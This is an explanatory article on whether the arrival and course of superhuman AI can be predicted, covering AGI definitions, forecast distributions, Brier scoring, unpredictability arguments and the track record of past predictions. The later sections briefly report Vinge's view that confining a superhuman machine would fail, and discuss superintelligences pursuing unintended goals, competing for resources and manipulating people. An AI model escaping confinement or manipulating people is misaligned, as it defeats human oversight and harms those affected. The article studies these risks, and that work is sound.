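# Can the arrival and course of superhuman AI be predicted, and how confident should forecasts be?

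## What is being forecast, and how a forecast is judged

Forecasts of superhuman artificial intelligence (AI) are estimates of when machines will outdo people at intellectual work and what will happen once they do. Researchers have made them since the 1950s, and current forecasts range from the next few years to the next century. Two forecasts with different dates may conflict or may concern different events. To tell which, a reader has to know what event each forecaster meant, how much probability the forecaster gave to other dates, and what would make the forecast correct.

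### The target events

The most common name for the event is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which broadly means AI that does most intellectual work at least as well as people. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) traces the term to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, who wrote of systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed". Shane Legg coined it independently in 2001. There is still no agreed definition. The charter of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *Our vision for the future of AGI*, published on OpenAI's website, has a looser definition, systems "generally smarter than humans". An AI that beat most people at exams but could not hold down a job would arguably meet the looser definition but not the charter's.

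Some researchers have tried to replace the yes-or-no question of whether a system is AGI with a scale. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) defines AGI as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, divides that into ten cognitive domains, and adapts psychological tests for humans to score AI systems on each. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 27% and its successor GPT-5 scored 57%, with long-term memory among the weakest areas. Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" uses levels instead of percentages. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), that framework puts frontier language models on the first level, "Emerging AGI", and reserves the usual meaning of AGI for a higher level that no public system has reached. The same paper describes a 2023 dispute over a research team's claim to see "sparks" of AGI in an early frontier model, in which the two sides largely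 agreed on what the model did but disagreed on whether it counted as AGI.

The largest surveys of AI researchers use the term high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which sets a higher bar. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) told respondents that HLMI exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", and asked them to consider feasibility, not adoption. The combined answers gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047. A similar question about occupations instead of tasks put the 50% date at 2116, which shows how much the wording of a question can matter.

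*Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Holden Karnofsky, 2016) defines transformative AI by its effect on the world, as AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. One of his more detailed tests is whether AI, working unaided and at roughly the cost of human labour, could do the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016. He deliberately included systems that lack many human abilities but speed up science enormously, so transformative AI could in principle come before AGI. Superintelligence is more advanced. Karnofsky uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition, which is any intellect far better than people at thinking in almost every field that matters. He also quotes an older definition of HLMI as a machine able to do most human professions as well as a typical human. That is much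 easier to achieve than HLMI as the recent surveys define it, so forecasts for the two should not be compared directly.

None of these terms has a precise boundary. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside. Hikers planning a route from the valley can sensibly talk about being inside the cloud or above it, but once the mist begins to thicken they will argue over whether they are in it yet. Ord thinks the argument over AGI has already started, because in February 2026 *Nature* ran a piece arguing that existing frontier AI should count as AGI. He would set the bar a little higher, though he grants that this is debatable. He concludes, in what seems the right view for forecasting, that a vague concept can still support a useful forecast twenty years ahead but supports a worse one two years ahead.

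### Arrival, direction and effect

An engineer and an economist can agree on the facts and still give different dates for the arrival of AGI. Suppose both expect that by 2030 some company will have a system that does nearly all office work as well as a good professional, and that employers and regulators will need another fifteen years to reorganise around it. Asked when AGI will arrive, the engineer says 2030, while the economist, who takes the question to be about the labour market, says 2045.

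Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the research organisation RAND, use the same pair of dates to separate three stages: first a system with the capability exists, probably inside the company that built it; then products and workplaces adopt it; finally its effects become measurable in productivity, jobs or national security. The delays between stages can be long. In American manufacturing, sector-wide productivity gains came two to four decades after factories first used electricity. Sarma and colleagues caution that software spreads faster, noting that ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch. But signing up for a chatbot is much easier than reorganising a firm, so the user count is weak evidence that the whole delay will shrink.

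Differences in definition do not explain all of the spread in forecast dates. In 2023, three well-known forecasters, Daniel Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil, each forecast when AI could replace 99% of the jobs that people then did fully remotely. Their central dates still differed greatly, as Ord's Forethought essay recounts, although their ranges overlapped a good deal.

A forecast can also cover what happens between the arrival of a capability and its effects on society: how quickly AGI leads to superintelligence, who controls the systems, and whether the systems do what their makers intend. Forecasters usually call the speed of this phase "takeoff". The AI Futures Project, which published the widely read scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025, argued in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that takeoff is at least as important to forecast as arrival and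 gets far less attention.

The forecasting website Metaculus gives some idea of how much less. In a 2026 copy of its question list, about 1,900 people had forecast the date of the first general AI system. Only 357 had forecast the gap between a weak form of AGI and superintelligence, with a median of 28 months. For the share of Americans in work five years after AGI, there were 28 forecasters. Their median was about 40%, against roughly 60% in recent years, but a median from so few people deserves less weight than one from a large crowd.

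Forecasts also depend on conditions that readers easily miss. Grace and colleagues asked respondents to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". In the summer of 2026 the AI Futures Project announced that it would from then on give dates for a world in which AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. The group admitted that it had not been clear about this before, and that some of its members' assumptions had differed from what its supplementary materials implied. Someone who forecasts 2030 under that condition can consistently believe that regulation will delay the event to 2035.

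### Timelines as distributions

An AI timeline is a forecast of when a given level of AI will arrive. It should be a probability distribution that spreads 100% across all possible dates, including very late ones, though people usually quote a single year. Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, has published his timeline in unusual detail. The table gives his distribution from early 2026, as Ord's essay reports it, for AI "at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks".

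| Point on the distribution | Date | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Early tail (10% mark) | 2027 | One chance in ten of arrival by this date |
| Most likely year (mode) | 2028 | The peak of the curve; 27% chance of arrival by this date |
| Median | 2030 | Even chance of arrival by this date |
| Late tail (90% mark) | After 2050 | One chance in ten of arrival later still |

The most likely year comes before the median because the distribution is lopsided. AI cannot arrive in the past, so the early side is short, while the late side extends for decades. Kokotajlo could therefore consistently think that 2028 was the most likely single year and that the event would probably not have happened by then. Forethought's essay also shows how wide the distribution is by dividing it into American presidential terms, with 28% for the present term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after that, and 24% for everything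 later. Ord's own distribution, for transformative AI, is wider, with a median of 2038 and an 80% interval that runs from three years to a hundred.

Newspapers have already misreported a forecast by confusing its mode with its median. When *AI 2027* came out, a member of its team explained in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that Kokotajlo's median for the decisive acceleration had slipped to 2028 during the writing, but the team kept 2027 because it was still his most likely year. Nine months later, several newspapers reported a large delay. As the AI Futures Project complained, they had compared the old most likely year with new figures based on medians. Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved from 2028 to the end of 2030, which is a real delay but smaller than the one reported. Forecasts can also move earlier. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that by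 April 2026 his median for a nearer milestone, an AI that a company would rather keep than its human software engineers, had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

### Resolution criteria, calibration and the Brier score

Judging a forecast requires a rule for deciding whether the event has happened. Forecasters call such rules resolution criteria, and for AGI the choice of criteria strongly affects the forecast. Metaculus runs two main AGI questions. The easier one, on "weakly general" AI, relies on tests such as a school mathematics examination and a Turing test, in which judges converse with a machine and a person and try to tell them apart. The harder one requires a longer, adversarial Turing test and includes a robotics task. In the 2026 copy, the median for the weak version was September 2027, with the middle half of the probability between September 2026 and November 2029. For the strong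 version, the median was November 2030, with the middle half between March 2028 and October 2036. The medians are about three years apart, even though both questions are on the same website and draw much the same forecasters.

Precise criteria have drawbacks. Sarma and colleagues observe that a question has to be narrow before anyone can settle it, and that narrow targets are easier to hit, so forecasting platforms probably give earlier dates than surveys with broader definitions. A question can also be clear but uninformative. Metaculus once asked whether OpenAI would claim that GPT-5 was AGI within 30 days of its release. The answer was "no", from which we learn something about the company's announcements but almost nothing about the model. Sometimes the criteria fail altogether. Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021) asked forecasters to date a prize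 for passing a Turing test. The website closed the question as "Ambiguous" in March 2025, so forecasts on it earn no score.

Where the criteria work, there are two standard ways to judge a forecaster. One is calibration, the match between stated probabilities and what happens. If a forecaster gives 70% to each of a hundred events and about seventy of them occur, they are well calibrated at 70%. Judging calibration requires a long record rather than a single forecast, because an event with a 70% chance fails to happen three times in ten.

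Calibration alone is also too easy a test. Suppose that it rains on 30% of days in some town. A forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella. A more useful forecaster, also perfectly calibrated, says 90% on a quarter of the days and 10% on the rest. The Brier score distinguishes the two. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. The first forecaster scores 0.21 and the second scores 0.09.

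The score also gives forecasters a reason to report their probabilities honestly. If the true probability of an event is q and the forecaster states p, the expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which equals (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The forecaster cannot change q(1 − q), which comes from chance. The other term is smallest when p equals q, so overstating or understating the probability makes the expected score worse.

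Suppose one forecaster gives an event a 10% chance, another gives it 25%, and it happens. Their scores are (0.10 − 1)² = 0.81 and (0.25 − 1)² = 0.56, both worse than the 0.25 that a forecast of 50% would have scored. If one of the two had the probability exactly right, and a judge began with no idea which, the event should raise the judge's confidence in the 25% forecaster from 50% to 71%, because 0.25 ÷ (0.25 + 0.10) is about 0.71. That shift is moderate, and it takes many such questions to establish that one person forecasts better than another.

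Three features of superhuman AI make these tools hard to apply. First, it has not arrived, at least on the stricter definitions, and forecasters' scores diverge only slowly until it does. If the AI in Kokotajlo's table had still not arrived by the end of 2028, his 27% would score 0.07 and a sceptic's 2% would score almost zero. Both are good scores, even though the two forecasters have very different expectations for the decade. Second, the event can happen only once, so every forecaster will be marked on the same outcome, and luck cannot even out over a run of similar cases. Third, the forecasts may themselves change the date, since a prediction that AGI is near can attract investment that hastens it or prompt regulation that delays it.

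## Theoretical arguments that superhuman intelligence cannot be predicted

The difficulties described so far concern how to score a forecast. Some writers go further and argue that parts of the future cannot be predicted, however skilled the forecaster is. The philosopher Karl Popper argued that nobody can foresee the growth of knowledge. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge argued that human foresight fails once greater-than-human intelligence exists. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argued that nobody can predict every move of an agent smarter than themselves. All of these arguments are partly right, but people often draw stronger conclusions from them than they support.

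### Popper on the growth of knowledge

Popper's target was "historicism", his name for theories that claim to find laws or patterns in history and to predict from them how societies will develop. Marx's theory that capitalism must give way to socialism is a prime example. In the 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*, Popper condensed his case into five steps, which McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, analyses as two premises and three inferences:

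1. The growth of human knowledge strongly affects the course of history.
2. No rational or scientific method can predict how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. So there can be no theory of history that works as theoretical physics does.
5. Historicism aims at such a theory, and therefore fails.

The second premise is decisive. Popper's reason for it was that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". *Can we predict the future course of history?*, an essay on the preface, uses the internet as an example. Anyone who had a clear idea in 1957 of the internet and how it would work would already have made the discovery, so it would no longer have been a future one. Popper admitted that this was not a proof, and in 1982 he published a formal one, meant to establish that no scientific predictor, "whether a human scientist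 or a calculating machine", can predict its own future results by scientific methods. If the proof is right, this limit applies to a superintelligence too.

The internet example depends on the words "how it would work", because people can describe what a machine does long before they know how to build it. In the 1960s, the statistician I. J. Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity, but he had no design for it. Popper's premise implies that Good could not have had a design without making the discovery himself, but it leaves open whether he could have estimated when somebody would make it.

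Forecasters can sometimes date an advance without knowing its content. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, described progress in computer hardware as "an amazingly steady curve" over several decades. Engineers sustained that curve with inventions that nobody could have specified at the start, but a forecaster who extended it would have done well. Sarma and colleagues see a similar regularity in AI. They think real predictive value comes from trends in computing power and from scaling laws, which are the measured relations between the resources used to train a model and its performance.

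Trends can also fail badly. McDonough's example is Thomas Malthus, who expected population growth to outrun finite resources and end in mass starvation. He could not know what people would later learn about growing food and limiting births. The hardware case seems different because the hardware curve measures the results of invention, so it already includes a normal pace of discovery, whereas Malthus in effect held knowledge fixed. Popper's argument is therefore a good reason to distrust forecasts like his. It is a weaker objection to forecasts that extrapolate the pace of discovery, though that pace may itself change for reasons nobody yet knows. The objection is also more serious if superhuman AI needs one unprecedented idea than if it needs thousands of small improvements.

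In the same preface, Popper accepted predictions that certain developments will follow under certain conditions. He said that his refutation covered historical developments only so far as the growth of knowledge may influence them. Routledge, the book's publisher, quotes Samuel Brittan's 2005 verdict that it "puts paid to all attempts at futurology", which goes further than Popper did. McDonough's example of a permitted prediction is the effect of a particular tax cut on the American economy over the next twelve months, and he thinks that confidence in such predictions runs out within about ten years. A forecast of what AI systems will be able to do if training budgets keep growing at their present rate is conditional in the same way, and it too becomes less reliable the further ahead it looks.

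The argument is most convincing about social effects, because a published forecast adds to what people know. McDonough points out that when Marx published his explanation of capitalism's weaknesses, he gave capitalists the information they needed to correct them and avert the revolution he had predicted. A forecast of mass unemployment from AI could likewise lead people to prevent it.

### Vinge's wall across the future

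Vinge presented his essay at a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center co-sponsored in March 1993. His argument concerns intelligence where Popper's concerned knowledge. Its last premise is implicit in the text:

1. People will create entities with greater-than-human intelligence, which Vinge expected by 2030.
2. Once such entities drive progress, it will go much faster and will include the creation of still more intelligent entities.
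3. The world that results will differ from the human past as much as humans differ from the lower animals.
4. People's models of the future rest on the human past.
5. So from that point on, people's models of the future will fail.

Vinge called this point the Singularity. He later explained that he was using the word as physicists and mathematicians do, for a place where a smooth, simple model breaks down. He did not mean that anything would become infinite.

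He supported the third premise with an analogy. Natural selection tests a change by letting animals live or die, while people can test ideas in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. He thought machines that did the same at much higher speeds would open a gap of similar size. He also cited science-fiction writers who felt "an opaque wall across the future" when they tried to write specific stories about future technology. The wall was getting closer. These writers could once set their fantasies millions of years ahead, but by 1993 even an empire within the solar system seemed to belong to a post-human age.

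Not every kind of superhuman mind would be impossible to predict. Vinge distinguished "weak superhumanity", a human-like mind running very fast, from "strong superhumanity", a mind of a different quality. He doubted that a dog's mind, sped up to live through a thousand years, would reach any human insight. If the first superhuman systems resemble fast, tireless human experts, much of what economists and historians know about experts should still apply to them. The argument for unpredictability is strong only for strong superhumanity, and Vinge conceded that it was hard to say precisely what that would be like.

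Even there, the writers' experience is evidence only about predicting details. A novelist has to decide what a character does on every page, but a forecast can be useful with far less detail. Vinge himself made several predictions about what would follow the arrival of superhuman intelligence. He expected the change to be faster than any earlier technical revolution, thought that attempts to confine a superhuman machine would fail, and considered human extinction possible. But he said he had only analogies to offer about what would happen a month or two after the event.

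Five years later, Vinge's critics got him to explain his idea more precisely. The economist Robin Hanson invited 34 people to comment on it for *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, and 13 did. *Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) quotes two of them at length. Nick Bostrom predicted that a superintelligence would spread into space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light, and that if several competed, economic rationality would make some of their behaviour predictable. Michael Nielsen proposed starting from the laws of physics and working out what they rule out.

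Nielsen's approach can already identify some limits on superintelligence. AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, gives the example of a pinball bouncing between disks. Each bounce multiplies the uncertainty about the ball's position by about five. After twelve bounces the uncertainty has grown by 5¹², or roughly 240 million, which turns an error the size of an atom into one the size of a disk. Since nobody can measure the ball's position more finely than the width of an atom, no intelligence could predict its path further.

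Hanson objected that a creature with human-level cognition can understand higher levels at least in general terms. Vinge answered that he had no "killer argument" against this. He restated his claim to say that progress would become "qualitatively less understandable" than in the past, and kept the stronger claim, that superhumans would be unknowable, as an intuition. He also found a more moderate picture increasingly plausible, in which the self-aware part of a superhuman mind is no deeper than a person's but draws on extraordinarily good intuition. In *Singularity*, a message to the open discussion that followed, Hanson (1998) concluded that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable".

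The moderate claim is hard to dispute, and it implies that forecasts should be vaguer about what happens after superhuman AI arrives than about what happens before. The critics' counterexamples do not change this. Bostrom's prediction about space assumes that a superintelligence would want to expand. Nielsen's exclusions do not depend on that assumption, but they rule out very little that a government or an employer would want to know about.

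### Predicting a smarter agent

The entry *Vinge's Principle* in the online reference work Arbital states Vinge's difficulty as a novelist more exactly. Its example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Anyone who knew exactly where Deep Blue would move could play at least as well by making the same moves. Programmers who want a superhuman chess player therefore have to give up the ability to predict its moves unaided. As a chess program gets stronger, an observer becomes less sure of its next move but more sure that it will win. Yudkowsky and others call this "Vingean uncertainty".

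Yampolskiy extends the first half of this to superintelligence in general, with a proof by contradiction. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, that person could make the same decisions, and so would be as smart as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person. Yampolskiy concludes that nobody can "precisely and consistently" predict a superintelligence's specific actions, even if they know its ultimate goals.

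The contradiction in Yampolskiy's proof arises only if a person can predict all of a superintelligence's decisions, or at least all those that require superhuman ability. Someone who correctly predicted nine decisions in ten would not necessarily be as intelligent, because the superintelligence's whole advantage might lie in the tenth. Inferring that a person who can predict every decision is equally smart also assumes that the person has no help. Someone with a second copy of Deep Blue could read the next move off a screen and still be a poor chess player. Arbital's version of the argument includes the condition "without machine aid", but Yampolskiy's proof does not. In practice, this exception may not help much with a superintelligence, since a copy good enough to predict it would be a second superintelligence, with the same dangers.

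Yampolskiy also mentions Rice's theorem, the computer science result that no single method can decide, for every possible program, whether it will show a given non-trivial behaviour. The theorem limits methods that must work for all programs, but it does not prevent people from proving what a particular program will do, and programmers regularly write such proofs.

Yampolskiy accepts that statistical predictions can still be better than random. He also cites Israeli and Goldenfeld, who found that some physical processes can be predicted on a larger scale even though the only way to work out their details is to run them step by step. This seems the right way to think about superintelligence, provided there is some larger-scale feature to predict.

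### Knowing the goal

In chess, that feature is who wins. The developers of Deep Blue and AlphaZero, a later game-playing program, knew their systems would try to win, and the systems did win, though the developers did not know which move they would make on each turn.

In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2008) argues that when a weak chess player believes Kasparov is better than some lesser grandmaster, the belief is about who will win, not which moves each will play. The weak player can only guess at the best move, and would make the same guess for both men.

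Suppose Deep Blue has twenty legal moves in a chess position, and a spectator who knows only the rules gives each a 5% chance. That forecast is perfectly calibrated, since exactly one of the twenty moves will happen. If a machine that picks moves at random took Deep Blue's place, the spectator would still give each move a 5% chance but would forecast a very different outcome for the game. The spectator would also think a strange move from the random machine was probably a blunder, while the same move from Deep Blue would suggest a strength that the spectator had missed.

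The spectator could predict the result because they knew Deep Blue's goal, which the rules of chess define, and knew that it was better than its opponent at achieving it. A superintelligence's goal may be uncertain, or, as Yampolskiy notes, its makers may know it only in abstract terms such as "make the world better".

Uncertainty about the goal can make a more capable agent harder to predict. Suppose a spectator thinks a chess player is equally likely to be trying to win or trying to lose. A beginner facing a grandmaster will almost certainly lose either way, so the spectator can predict the result confidently. Deep Blue facing an amateur will get whichever result it is trying for, so the spectator can be only 50% confident of either one. Similarly, a forecaster who gives a 70% chance that a superintelligence will pursue what its makers intended cannot be 95% sure that they will get what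 they wanted, unless its other possible goals would produce the same result. Knowing that the system is highly capable supports a conditional prediction that if it has a particular goal, and the goal is achievable, the outcome will probably satisfy it. To estimate the probability that it has that goal, the forecaster needs other evidence, such as how people built the system and how it has behaved.

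Bostrom suggested that forecasters could reduce the uncertainty by listing the possible end states and giving each a probability. Influential people at the time of the first superintelligence will probably hold one of a fairly small number of values, and each value would tend to lead to a different end state. But the list is only useful if the system's makers succeed in giving it the values they intend.

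Another approach is to predict behaviour that would serve almost any goal, an idea known as instrumental convergence. Yampolskiy quotes a passage in which Arbital's contributors imagine people finding a huge alien machine. They could guess from its superconducting cables that it moves electrical power efficiently, without knowing what the power was for. Similarly, a superintelligence with almost any ambitious goal would have a use for energy. Yampolskiy goes much further, asserting that all sufficiently intelligent agents will converge on the same instrumental goals, which reduce to a single drive to become as intelligent as possible, but his paper does not demonstrate this. The weaker claim gives forecasters some reason to expect competition over resources, but little basis for predicting how people would live afterwards.

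How well people can predict a superintelligence's actions also depends on how well they understand the field in which it acts. Chemists know enough to be confident that no agent, however smart, will turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical reactions. Human psychology is much less well understood, so a superintelligence might influence people by methods that nobody would recognise in advance as workable. Similarly, someone in the tenth century would have failed to foresee most of the ways that people from the twentieth century could defeat them.

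### Which questions the arguments affect

The arguments apply unequally to the arrival of superhuman AI, the direction it takes afterwards, and its effects on society.

| Argument | Arrival | Direction | Social effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popper | Hides the inventions still needed, but not necessarily their date | Hides what AI systems will discover | Strong, because people respond to new knowledge, including forecasts |
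| Vinge | Almost none, since foresight fails only afterwards | Makes developments harder to understand | Makes effects harder to understand |
| Yudkowsky and Yampolskiy | Little, since no agent is yet smarter than people | Hides the individual steps; the outcome depends on the goal | Depends on the goal and on how well people understand their own society |

The arrival column needs two qualifications. Vinge thought he could date the Singularity from hardware trends, but he also expected the event that set it off to surprise even the researchers involved. If AI systems come to do most of the work of improving AI, the last steps towards superintelligence will also depend partly on decisions made by systems already better than people at some of that work.

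None of the arguments favours a late arrival over an early one. If nobody can foresee the missing ideas, predicting that they will take a century is no better justified than predicting five years. Someone persuaded by all of these arguments should spread their probability widely over possible dates, and even more widely over what happens afterwards.

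## The record of past predictions

Many people have predicted when human-level or superhuman machines would arrive, and enough of those dates have passed to compare the predictions with what happened.

### The famous predictions

The table lists the best-known predictions that individuals made before 2000. Luke Muehlhauser (2016) tracked down the originals of most of the early ones for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation.

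| Forecaster | Year | Prediction | Due | Result by the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Herbert Simon, AI pioneer | 1957 | A computer will be world chess champion within ten years | 1967 | Thirty years late |
| Herbert Simon | 1960 | Machines will be capable, within twenty years, of "any work that a man can do" | 1980 | Failed |
| I. J. Good, statistician | 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine is "more probable than not" within the twentieth century | 2000 | Failed |
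| Marvin Minsky, AI pioneer | 1967 | Researchers will have "substantially solved" AI within a generation | About 1995 | Failed |
| Hans Moravec, roboticist | 1988 | Human-level machines | 2010 | Failed |
| Vernor Vinge, mathematician | 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence | 2030 | Open |
| Ray Kurzweil, inventor | 1999 | Human-level AI | 2029 | Open |

Simon's sentence about work is probably the most quoted of these. Lists such as *Timeline of AI timelines* date it to 1965, which would make it due in 1985, but Muehlhauser found it in a text from 1960. He doubts that Simon meant anything like HLMI, because in the same passage Simon expected people to keep a comparative advantage in rough manual work, some problem-solving and face-to-face services. Muehlhauser's reading seems too generous, because people would have a comparative advantage in some jobs even if machines were better at everything.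 The passage softens Simon's forecast for employment but not his claim about what machines would be able to do.

Good was more careful. If "more probable than not" meant 60%, his 1965 prediction has a Brier score of 0.36, only moderately worse than the 0.25 he would have received for saying 50%. In 1962 he had guessed 1978, but by 1970 his guess was about 1994, give or take ten years.

The most damaging quotation attributed to Minsky is unreliable. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted him as predicting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in "from three to eight years". Minsky denied saying it when he saw it in print. Another researcher whose work the article covered complained of imaginary quotations, and the reporter called Alan Turing "Ronald". Minsky's genuine statements are vaguer. In 1961 Minsky, who was then 33 and lived until 2016, said that "within our lifetime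 machines may surpass us in general intelligence".

Moravec and Kurzweil both based their predictions on hardware. Moravec extended the trend in computer power until it reached his estimate of the brain's. According to Epoch AI's *What AI can currently do is not the story*, Kurzweil put the brain at about 10¹⁶ operations per second and used Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip, to arrive at 2029. He has also made the testable prediction that "a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029", and has a bet on it with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor.

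Kurzweil's and Vinge's dates are now close to mainstream forecasts. Sarma and colleagues report that in early 2026 some leaders of frontier AI companies expected AGI within one to four years. The median forecast for Metaculus's harder AGI question is slightly later than Kurzweil's date, but that question requires more than passing a Turing test. Vinge's prediction is harder to fulfil than Kurzweil's, since a machine could pass for a person in conversation without being more intelligent than people.

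### What other computer scientists expected

Many computer scientists expected human-level AI to take longer than Simon and Minsky predicted. In *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, Donald Michie (1973) published a 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or close to machine intelligence. The poll asked how long it would take for a computing system to show intelligence at adult human level. About 27% answered twenty years or less, 32% chose the next option, fifty years, and 42% chose more than fifty.

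Later writers disagree about what the middle answer meant. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, take the poll to show that a majority expected to wait fifty years or more. Muehlhauser treats the middle group as expecting AI in twenty to fifty years, which leaves only the 42% expecting it later. The poll seems to have offered just five options, so a respondent who expected to wait thirty-five years may have rounded up. On either reading, the largest group expected human-level machines after 2022, and on the usual definitions they were right that none would exist by then.

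Katja Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, notes that the most widely used collection of predictions contains only eleven from before 1980 besides those in Michie's poll. If the people in Michie's poll disagreed with those eleven, the eleven look like the outliers. She also notes that the poll's median prediction was fifty years away, compared with thirty to forty years in almost every survey up to 2015. But respondents were not asked how confident they were, and Michie himself wrote that forecasting lacked an "objective basis".

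Some well-known scientists were sceptical too, but they seldom gave dates, so their doubts don't appear in lists of predictions. In 1963 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, thought that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future". When Minsky offered to bet on what computers would eventually do, John Pierce, who directed research at Bell Labs, asked, "how long do we have to wait? Will I live so long?"

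The collection has only three predictions of human-level AI published by individuals from 1971 to 1992, two of them Moravec's, so researchers did not keep promising it every year. AI had a commercial boom in the early 1980s, but Muehlhauser concludes that the excitement was mainly about "expert systems", programs that imitated specialists on narrow tasks.

### Armstrong and Sotala's study

The main systematic study of these predictions is Armstrong and Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI* (2012). They had theoretical reasons to expect the predictions to be poor. Experts tend to judge well when a task repeats and they soon learn whether they were right, and forecasters of human-level AI have neither advantage. Armstrong and Sotala also distinguished work that needs only time and money, which people can schedule fairly well, from work that needs a new insight. They gave the example of the Riemann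 hypothesis, which mathematicians had then been trying to prove for about 150 years. Predictions that AI will arrive once computers match the brain's speed assume that no new insight is needed, and the study found that forecasters often failed to defend this assumption.

The data came from a collection that Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter had assembled for the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It held 257 predictions about AI since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for a machine with human-comparable abilities. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year. If the forecaster gave a range, he used the midpoint, and if they gave a year with a 50% chance, he used that year. He counted a survey of many experts as one entry, using the median expert's date. If someone had predicted only a partial AI or a superintelligence, he used the date unchanged. He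 also labelled each forecaster as an expert or a non-expert, based on whether they worked in a relevant field.

Experts' predictions often differed by fifty years. Dates 16 to 25 years ahead were especially popular, accounting for 21 of the 62 expert predictions (34%) and 13 of the 33 non-expert predictions (39%). Good's guesses fit this pattern: in 1959 he thought a useful artificial brain was about 20 years away, in 1962 he expected his machine in 16 years, and in 1970 he expected it in 24. One proposed explanation is that such a date makes a researcher's work seem relevant but is too far off to embarrass them during their current career. Fifteen of the predictions had failed by 2012, and these had been made about as far in advance as the rest. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expertise had not visibly improved the predictions and that forecasters should be much less certain.

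The finding about expertise is weaker than it sounds. Armstrong and Sotala compared the experts' graph with the non-experts' by eye, and with so few predictions, the true shares in the 16-to-25-year range could differ by twenty percentage points undetected. The graphs also show how far ahead people predicted AI would arrive, not how accurate they were. A prediction of "twenty years" counts the same whether it was made in 1960 or 2010, although the first was wrong and the second may yet be right. Disagreement among experts is better evidence of poor accuracy, because two predicted dates fifty years apart cannot both be nearly right.

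### Who gets into the record

AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes how the group cleaned the same collection. It removed duplicates, survey results and most repeat predictions by the same person, and added some missing predictions, leaving 65 in total. It also replaced Armstrong's coding, which could count "within about 100 years" as 50 years and "in about 100 years" as 100, although the two speakers probably mean much the same thing. AI Impacts instead recorded the year by which each statement implied that AI was more likely than not. The median of these years was 2037.

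Predictions made before and after 2000 placed AI about equally far in the future. The exceptions were six predictions from before 1980, which all placed it less than the overall median of thirty years away. If each had an independent 50% chance of falling below the median, the probability that all six would is 1.6%. This is evidence that the earliest public forecasters were unusually optimistic, but it rests on only six predictions.

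The group then looked for selection bias. People who expect rapid progress in AI are more likely to enter the field, and those who think human-level AI is near are more likely to specialise in AGI. This would make their forecasts early for reasons unrelated to what they know. Among predictions made since 2000, the median was 2033 for AGI researchers and 2051 for other AI researchers. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* treats this gap as evidence of a bias of up to about two decades, but acknowledges that AGI researchers might simply know more about the subject. That possibility deserves more weight now that, as Sarma and colleagues report, prediction markets and models based on computing power have central estimates in the 2030s, closer to the AGI researchers' median. The gap is based on only 13 AGI researchers and 16 others.

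Another bias comes from who decides to publish. Someone who expects AI in ten years has more reason to write a book about it than someone who expects it in a hundred. The way researchers collect predictions can make this worse. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* notes that the original collection included Kurzweil's side of the 2029 bet but not Kapor's, although both were predictions. Median predictions from surveys, where everyone answers the same question, were later than those from public statements by similar people. AI Impacts roughly estimates the difference at less than a decade.

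The collection is also narrow because, as Muehlhauser found, about 70% of its 65 predictions came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists that formed in the 1990s, and people whom one interviewer questioned in 2011 and 2012. MIRI, which commissioned the search, had links to the futurist circle. Searchers with other contacts might have found a rather different set of dates.

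Predictions about AI do not fit the "Maes–Garreau law", which holds that people predict marvellous technologies for the end of their own lives, just in time to be saved. If they did, a forecaster of 30 would typically put AI about fifty years away and one of 70 about ten, so age and waiting time would have a strong negative correlation. AI Impacts found a correlation of −0.017, practically zero. Armstrong and Sotala, using life expectancies, found that only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. The idea came from a survey by Pattie Maes about uploading human minds into computers, but nobody kept the data, according to AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law*. Wishful thinking may well be stronger about uploading, because it would save a life more directly than human-level AI would.

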